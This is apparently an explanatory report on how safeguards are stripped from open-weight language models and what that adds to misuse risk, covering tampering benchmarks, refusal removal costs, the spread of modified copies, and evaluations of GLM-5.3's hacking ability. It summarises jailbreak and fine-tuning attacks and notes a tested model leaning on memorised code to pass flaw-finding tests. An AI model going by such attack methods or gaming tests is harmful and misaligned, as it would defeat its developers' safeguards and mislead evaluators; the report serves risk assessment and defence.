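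Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Fine-tuning models on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates from near zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples, and even those that conflicted least with the safety training, did comparable damage to the few unusual, conflicting examples that earlier researchers had blamed. They argue that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

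If they are right, accidental damage should be easy to repair, and a few safety examples did restore the refusals. This helps a company that has weakened its model by mistake, but people who removed the refusals on purpose have no reason to restore them.

### TamperBench: 21 models, nine kinds of tampering

These studies used different models, attacks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. Some had not been through post-training, others were chat models, and five were versions of one Llama chat model that other researchers had strengthened against attacks.

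Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. One updated all the weights, and the other trained a small add-on, which takes less computation. Another two used the same two methods with harmful examples. A fifth used harmful examples in French to test whether the damage would carry over to English. Three more were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with wording like that used in jailbreaks. The ninth interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

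The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To measure usefulness, they gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects with ten options per question. They tried 40 variations of each kind of fine-tuning on each model and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original test score.

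Without the limit on lost usefulness, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the test. The limit matters because a model that agrees to every request but gets most answers wrong would not be much help to a criminal.

Even with the limit, every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging, and one form of it produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But its average of 0.84 was barely above the 0.81 and 0.82 for plain training on harmful examples, so an attacker doesn't need to be especially clever.

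The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence all did about equally badly, with worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral's chat model was among the worst, but it already scored 0.64 before tampering. The Qwen3 chat models did somewhat better than their counterparts without post-training. The 4-billion-parameter chat model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its counterpart. The Llama chat models did worse than their counterparts, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. Size offered no protection in a smaller test of larger models, where Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93.

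The strengthened model that did best used a defence called TAR, which reduced the worst score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, this model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version and about 10% for guessing. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24%.

In February, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence. In the August version, where it appears as CRL, it limited the damage from harmless fine-tuning but made almost no difference to malicious tampering (a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 without it). The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks. CTRL and T-Vaccine did worst. They lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below chance and still left the models with average harmfulness scores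 of at least 0.70. Ordinary training on the data used for CTRL did similar damage, so the method itself may not be the cause.

The exact scores depend on the judge. With a different automated judge, the average for the ordinary Llama chat model under malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and TAR looked much stronger, at 0.41. Neither judge checked whether the instructions would work in practice, and the comparison covers mostly small, older models. But both judges' scores showed that tampering made the models far more harmful, and nothing in the results suggests that a model with ordinary refusal training would resist it.

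### Teaching a model something new

A model that no longer refuses can still help only with what it is able to do. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) removed refusals from six models in two different ways and found that fewer refusals are necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. The smallest models in TamperBench show the same thing. The smallest Qwen3 model without post-training scored lower after tampering than the 8-billion-parameter one, although both refused about equally often. The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

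Teaching a model a skill it lacks takes much more work than removing its refusals. A few general examples can remove refusals, because they only need to change how the model responds to requests. Examples that teach a laboratory technique have to contain the technique, in enough detail and variety for the model to apply it to new cases. The attacker has to find or write these examples and then check whether the model's answers are correct, which takes the expertise that many attackers would be hoping to get from the model.

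Restoring a skill that a model appears to have lost takes much less training than teaching it a new one. Proud and Fram suppressed a model's ability to write programs in Perl, and in five runs they did so without noticeable harm to its other skills. In all five, training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Eight examples could hardly teach Perl to a model that had never seen it, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights.

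There is no sharp line between recovering a skill and teaching one, and enough data and computing can add almost any skill to a model. Casper and colleagues mention open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But teaching a skill takes more data and computing than recovering one, and developers rely on that difference when they keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. An attacker who removes that model's refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge.

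## How do many modifiable copies change the threat model?

A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model can copy the modified file for almost nothing and give it to anyone, and the developer may never find out. A threat model for open weights therefore has to cover the people who receive modified copies as well as the people who make them.

### Hosted and open-weight models, point by point

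Suppose one attacker has an ordinary account with a hosted service and another has downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability. Their positions differ in at least six ways, most of which Casper and colleagues describe.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can reach | The chat page or programming interface, and sometimes a fine-tuning service | The weights, the model's internal activity and any filter that comes with it |
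| Number of tries | As many as the attacker can make before the provider closes the account | As many as the attacker's hardware and patience allow |
| Chance of being noticed | Real, because every request passes through the provider's servers | Close to zero while the attacker works offline |
| How long a success lasts | Until the provider fixes the fault or changes the model | As long as somebody keeps the file |
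| Handing it to others | The attacker can share the wording, but wide use makes a fix more likely | The attacker can share the modified model, which works for everyone who can run it |
| Repair or recall | The provider can update or withdraw the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a better version but cannot reach existing copies |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

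These advantages of hosting help only if the provider uses them. Grok 4.5's provider could in principle watch every request, but FAR.AI still found a cheap jailbreak for the model.

An attacker with a private copy of a model can prepare an attack without the provider or defenders noticing. Defenders may still spot the attack itself, because a phishing page needs a server and ransomware has to run on the victim's network. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that such an attacker can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender", which is right about the provider but only partly right about defenders.

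Modified copies keep working but don't improve, so an attacker who wants newer abilities needs someone to modify a newer model. This may not take long. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified copies and the software that uses them, describes one account that modified models from 72 families in 79 days.

### How much difference do bans and extra tries make?

Here is an invented example. Each attempt to jailbreak a hosted model succeeds with probability 1%, and each failure leads to a ban with probability 5%. An attempt can then end in success (1%), in a failure with a ban (0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%), or in a failure without a ban, which leaves the attacker where they started. Only success or a ban settles the matter, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

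0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

On average the attacker gets about 17 attempts before one or the other happens.

Someone else has a private copy of the same model and makes 300 attempts. Nobody can ban them, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Both people face the same refusals, and the second has not even touched the weights. The whole difference comes from the ban.

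The gap shrinks if the first attacker can open new accounts. Their chance of success rises to about 60% with five accounts used one after another, and to about 95% with sixteen. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to get another account. It helps very little if a throwaway email address is enough, and more if the provider checks payment details or identity documents, or recognises that the new account belongs to someone it has already banned.

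The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over requests, and the model answers one request in ten with a probability of 10% per try and never answers the other nine. A single try at a random request still succeeds 1% of the time, but 300 tries at the same request succeed only about 10% of the time, because extra tries don't help with most requests. The hosted attacker's chance also falls, to about 7%, so most of the advantage of a private copy disappears.

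Real attackers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, while a provider can learn from the same failures and improve its filters. If no wording works, someone with a private copy can change the weights instead.

### Removing safeguards once for many users

Suppose that removing a model's refusals costs $1,000 in labour and computing. If 1,000 people use the result, the removal costs $1 per person. Each of them still needs a computer that can run the model, but nobody has to repeat the removal.

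People also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but the more a jailbreak is used, the sooner the provider is likely to fix it. If a jailbreak also costs $1,000 to find, and each use has a 1% chance of leading the provider to fix it, it will last for 100 uses on average, or $10 per use. The chance that it still works on the thousandth use is 0.99^999, or about 0.004%.

Almost the same calculation works against the developer of an open-weight model. If 1,000 people modify the model, for whatever purpose, and each copy independently has a 99% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all the copies keep them is 0.99^1000, again about 0.004%. On average, ten copies would lose them. The provider of a hosted model can protect every user after catching a single misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to rely on all 1,000 people to keep the safeguards intact.

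Independence is a strong assumption here too. People who fine-tune the same model on the same popular collection of examples may get similar results, so their copies could mostly keep or lose their safeguards together. If every copy had the same outcome, the chance that all 1,000 keep their safeguards would be 99%. But some people remove refusals on purpose, so the developer of any popular open-weight model should assume that at least one copy without safeguards exists.

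The existence of a copy without safeguards is weak evidence of harm. If a hobbyist makes one and nobody else downloads it, it does no damage unless the hobbyist misuses it. One copy at the top of the search results may well matter more than ten that nobody can find.

There is some evidence that most copies attract little interest. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, and only about 8% had more than 10,000 downloads. 10a Labs found that new public software projects using such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began around mid-2025, when a service that makes downloaded models easy to run was maturing, but the supply of newly modified models didn't jump until November. One family of models powered 30% of the projects, mainly because that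 service offered it by default.

Ease of access may not be the whole explanation, since people were building more AI software of every kind in 2025. Still, the timing suggests that the number of unsafe copies is a poor measure of how much people use them, and that a few convenient copies can account for much of the use.

### Who needs a ready-made copy?

Shared copies of a model with its safeguards removed help unskilled attackers most, because they may not know how to modify a model themselves. A skilled attacker, such as a criminal group with a programmer who understands machine learning, can remove the safeguards without help, so a shared copy only saves some time.

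Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, draws a similar distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering models without them to everybody, unrestricted.

Skilled users also help unskilled ones directly. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving models without safeguards. About 20 promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users explained to others how to build their own alternatives to the malicious chatbots that criminals sell, and some supplied the scripts.

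The boundary between the two kinds of attacker has changed, however. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Figures from 10a Labs are consistent with this. People published about 89 newly modified models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a program that automates the work came into use. The number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The models they modify come from both Western and Chinese developers, and the Chinese share rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half, mostly because Alibaba's Qwen models are so widely used.

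If removal takes only a few minutes, a ready-made copy saves even an unskilled person less effort than it used to. Hardware may then be the bigger obstacle. About 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The largest open-weight models may need rented servers, which an organised group can more easily afford.

Some attackers don't need a modified copy. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking. Sometimes a flimsy claim that they were protecting their own company was enough. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers have seen is not very good, and that attackers don't yet have the skill to do what they want to do. Even with a model that never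 refuses, an unskilled person still has to judge whether its code works and find a way into somebody's network.

### What refusals do for everyone else

Most people who run an open-weight model are not attackers and have no reason to look for a modified copy, so refusal training still works for them much as the model's developer intended.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, nearly all plainly worded. On average, the unmodified models complied at least partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. An automated judge scored the answers, and its scores matched Sokhansanj's own labels on all but one of 300 samples. But 25 models is a small selection, and partial compliance may include answers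 of little use to anyone.

Refusals can help when someone asks on impulse, or when the user is a teenager or a person in crisis. They also help a company that runs an open-weight model for its customers and doesn't want it to give instructions for a crime. These users are unlikely to spend an evening looking for a way around a refusal. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worried less about the information modified models give than about how they can encourage people. In a demonstration, some responded cheerfully to plans for a bomb. He feared this could lead someone with no other social contact further towards violence. An unmodified model that refuses at the start doesn't give that encouragement.

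This group may also be by far the largest. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for 8,608 collections of model files that appeared to lack safeguards, while one ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights had 38.4 million by itself. Refusal training may therefore still prevent many careless or impulsive misuses, even if a determined attacker can remove it in minutes, provided that people who adapt these models don't weaken it by accident.

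### How far modified copies have spread

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. In May, NPR had reported that the site hosted over 6,000 models modified with the refusal-direction method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Other counts are higher. Lin and colleagues had found their 11,598 models by July 2025, and Sokhansanj had found 8,608 collections of files by September. 10a Labs counted 3,471 newly modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models.

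These numbers don't establish a trend, because each survey counted something different. Lin and colleagues included some models that had never had safeguards. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that nobody had modified to remove refusals. 10a Labs had a language model sort its search results and did not check the sorting by hand. All of these counts are small compared with the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Sokhansanj's collection would be about 0.4% of that total.

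Many of these models reach ordinary computers as repackaged copies. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 compresses a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The weights become less precise, so the model may lose some accuracy, but it can run on much cheaper hardware. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of other models. In a small test, compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests and the models they came from answered 72%, so compression had not restored the refusals.

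Most of the people who repackage models are not the ones who modify them. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts that published modified models also repackaged them. Each modified model had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, but other accounts turned one producer's 192 models into roughly 1,800 copies. Three accounts made 52% of all repackaged copies. One of the busiest accounts took requests from the public.

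Copies can outlive the file they came from. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found were also available on at least one of five other hosting platforms. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs reports that other copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many, so its data are stronger evidence that duplicates are common than that removal achieves nothing. Because a few accounts do so much of the repackaging, hosting sites' rules could affect how easy the copies are to find.

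### What download figures can and cannot tell

The 43.1 million downloads in Sokhansanj's survey do not represent 43.1 million people. Hugging Face publishes no count of individual users, and someone who runs a model on a new machine or rented server may download it again. The survey also lacked figures for 837 of the collections.

On the other hand, one download can serve many people. People can pass the file on privately, which leaves no public record. A company may also download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers, but Sokhansanj found few signs of this at the time. Of the 529 models listed by a large service that gives access to many companies' models, only one was without safeguards.

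Lin and colleagues report that one model without safeguards had been downloaded more than 19 million times, but that model is a developer's original release and had no safeguards to remove. Their averages imply about 179 million downloads for the whole set. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of those downloads, and most of the ten are also developers' own releases. These releases can be misused too, but their popularity doesn't show how many people want models with the refusals removed.

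Downloads of modified copies are also concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts served 61% of them and the top 20 served 86%.

### Paid access

People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. This trade is older than the recent boom in modified copies. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that sellers of malicious AI services often put their own interface on an existing model that lacked safeguards. Of the four such models the researchers listed, the two hosted models from OpenAI were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages than the two that anyone could download.

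Lin and colleagues later identified 52 web applications that used downloadable models without safeguards. About 37% charged a subscription, 35% sold credits and the rest were free. One had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, although the researchers found only 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid. Its models had new names, which hid their origins.

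Most of these applications offered sexual role-play, and ten of the 52 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues classed both as cybercriminal activities, but much sexual role-play is legal for adults, so the total overstates the amount of crime.

10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to models without safeguards alongside mainstream ones, with prices starting at $0.20 per million input tokens. The company behind the service had commissioned one of these models from a hobbyist developer, and volunteers then repackaged the same weights 73 times as free copies for people to run at home.

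A customer of such a service gives up some of the advantages of a private copy, because the operator can see requests, keep records and close accounts. Other providers can do the same, but this operator has deliberately chosen a model that rarely refuses. A ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals who would rather not depend on a seller can now build a substitute from an open-weight model.

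### Evidence of criminal use

Nobody can centrally monitor private copies, so most of the evidence comes from what people publish or say about themselves. NPR reports that a member of a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have used a model without safeguards to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get past a model's refusals, and another user recommended a program that removes them. These cases show that people with criminal aims know about modified models, but not that the models made an attack possible.

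Published software is easier to count but hard to classify. 10a Labs found 1,643 public projects that used or recommended models without safeguards, and a language model labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious. That label covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier reviewed 229 such projects by hand and found 14 (6%) built for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Most of the others appeared to have harmless purposes.

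Criminal projects may have become more common between the two surveys, but the surveys also used different definitions. 10a Labs did not have people check its labels, so the 25% is a rough estimate at best. Published code is also not evidence that people use it, and the projects averaged about seven "stars", which other programmers can give to show approval. Competent criminals would not normally put their tools on a public website, so the surveys could also miss the most serious cases.

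The developer of the program behind the recent surge told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and Hunter said police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. NPR notes that hosted models have also helped people plan mass violence despite their safeguards. A count of modified models therefore doesn't show how many crimes they contribute to, or how many of those crimes would have happened anyway.

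### Image models and child abuse material

The clearest evidence of serious harm from modified copies involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes how this material spreads. The foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to examine such images so it can get them removed. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, and some could produce likenesses of identified abuse victims. These models are small add-on files that change what a larger image model produces. People can share them privately and use them offline, so removing one from a website does not stop people who already have a copy from using it. The foundation says that making such models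 once required technical specialists but that ordinary users can now do it.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and the analysts saw offenders start using them immediately.

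The number of videos rose far more than the total. The foundation's two-year figure of 15,036 implies about 7,000 images and videos in 2024, so the total grew by roughly 15%. The analysts suspect that offenders have moved from making still images to videos. The totals also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports, and the foundation does not say how many items came from open-weight models. The material is still direct evidence of harm, which the surveys of language models cannot provide.

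Language models may not follow the same course. Image models usually have far fewer weights, so people could run and modify them at home much earlier. The offenders could also teach a model something new because they already had abusive images to train it on. Someone who wants a language model's help with a weapon usually has no working examples to train it on.

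## How much danger does the loss of safeguards add?

A language model without safeguards adds danger only if it lets people do harm they could not otherwise do. The added danger depends on what the model can do, how easily its safeguards can be removed, and what an attacker could do without the model. Even a very capable model may add little if criminals can already buy the same help elsewhere.

### The safety gap and marginal risk

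The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In 2025 FAR.AI published the Safety Gap Toolkit, software for measuring it. The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, before and after removing their safeguards. They found that the gap widened as the models got bigger.

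Suppose refusals cut the share of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly to 5%, whatever its size. If a small model could answer 30% of them without refusals and a large one 80%, removing refusals would add 25 percentage points for the small model and 75 for the large one. A developer that makes its model more capable without changing the refusal training would therefore increase what an attacker gains by removing that training.

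Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other means. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to break into company networks in one year, and 20 succeed with the tools they already have. With help from a new open-weight model, 22 would succeed if its refusals stayed in place and 30 if someone removed them. The modified model adds ten break-ins, eight of them because its refusals were removed. A full estimate would also count people who would never have tried without the model and subtract the break-ins that defenders prevent by using it.

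As with Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, the added danger depends heavily on what else is available. If another developer releases an equally capable model a month later, the second model's marginal risk is close to zero, although thirty break-ins still happen. Each developer in a series of such releases can truthfully say that its model adds little risk to the one before, even as the number of break-ins keeps rising. Anyone who calls a model's marginal risk low should therefore say whether they are comparing it with a world without AI or with last month's open-weight release.

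### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated how long it takes open-weight models to match the hacking skills of the best hosted ones. It tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and looked for older hosted models that had done about as well.

Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 required an expert with at least ten years in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

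AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking in its time.

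AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the network suggests a longer lag, so the range fits the best open-weight model better than it fits the runner-up. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

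The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone using the cheaper models can make up for some of the lag with extra attempts.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. To put models that had taken different tests on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

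1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point higher score multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about ten times in eleven. Because each model gets only one ability score, a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

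CAISI's results were less favorable than Z.ai's own, which had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on it, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences.

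The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must write the most powerful exploit it can. The best outcome for an attacker is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The leading US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

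Estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, trails the best US models at hacking. CAISI put the lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The indexes combine different tests, so the gap between four months and seven may reflect the choice of tests more than disagreement about the model.

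AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The safeguards on hosted models do not fully preserve this lag. Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can improve an open-weight model's harmful abilities by training it on answers that a hosted model's safeguards permit.

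### Models that hardly refused in the first place

Removing safeguards adds no danger where the safeguards were not stopping anyone. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added whichever of 30 published jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a criminal purpose. Here the model worked as an agent, running programs and acting on the results over as many as 300 turns, and it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

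The safety gap of these models is close to zero for work of this kind, even though the unmodified models can already do it. A small safety gap can therefore mean either that a model has few dangerous abilities or that it has them and its safeguards leave them open to everyone. To tell which, one has to look at both the gap and what the model can do without safeguards.

CAISI switched off the US models' external safeguards when it measured their abilities, but left every model's refusal training in place. It never tested a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and says its safeguard results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompting.

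### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's tests

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company thought the model was capable enough at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to do safety work.

A month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, a team at Anthropic published its own tests of the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders since April because it could build complete exploits without human help.

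Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not release the weights of its own models, so it gains if governments and customers come to see open weights as dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI also sells access to hosted models. These interests are a reason to check both companies' measurements against other people's, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

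*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's results, describes tests that all ran in isolated environments against targets created only for testing. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

On another set of 100 tasks, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. But a model with a 1% chance on each task would still score zero about 37% of the time, so the older models may have had some of this ability.

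Anthropic's researchers also tried the models on more realistic work. One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. That session took 20 minutes of human attention and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Security professionals chose the targets and supervised both sessions, so these results are better evidence of how much the models help experts than of how much they would help beginners.

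To test the safeguards, the team placed GLM-5.3 in a simulated world and asked it to attack a critical system. It refused when asked outright. It complied 64% of the time when given a cover story, and 92% of the time when the team wrote the start of its reasoning. After the team altered the weights, it complied every time. The team ran each variant 50 times.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, only the cover story really tested Claude, which refused. The two stronger attacks involve writing the start of a model's reasoning, which Anthropic does not let customers do, and altering its weights, which nobody outside the company can do. The result fairly reflects what hosting prevents, but it doesn't show that Claude's own refusals would survive those two attacks or a more determined jailbreaker.

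Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of computing on one specialised chip, at a cost of roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. Other people had put modified copies online within days of the release.

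This is far more than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues needed for a much smaller model in 2024. It is less than the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI thinks an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. For a hobbyist, the bigger obstacle is that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware.

### What independent testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, before Anthropic's, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but clearly weaker than the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, while the best US model scored 100%. On a harder test the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

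These scores look worse for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's near tie, partly because the testers scored results differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best model available in September. If GLM-5.3 roughly equals Mythos Preview, which came out about four months before it, the two assessments agree quite well.

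Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, suggest that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. On a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

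The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose its own route and recover from mistakes. It completed three of them at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model refused nothing, so someone with that kind of task would not have needed to remove any safeguards.

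Irregular also found that some tests may overstate how well models find flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to spot them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can show what was changed. That wouldn't help it find real flaws in new or private software. Hosted models also do this, so it could inflate all the models' results but may not change their ranking much. The attack simulations were a separate test.

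In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to the news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Testers with different interests and the model's developer broadly agree about its abilities. The bypass rates and the cost of removing safeguards are Anthropic's own measurements, but they are believable because other groups had already removed refusals from many open-weight models at low cost and with little loss of ability.

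### What attackers could do without the model

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a market in phishing kits and ransomware platforms that let people with few skills carry out attacks even before they could use AI. A model that writes an ordinary phishing page adds little for someone who can buy a better one.

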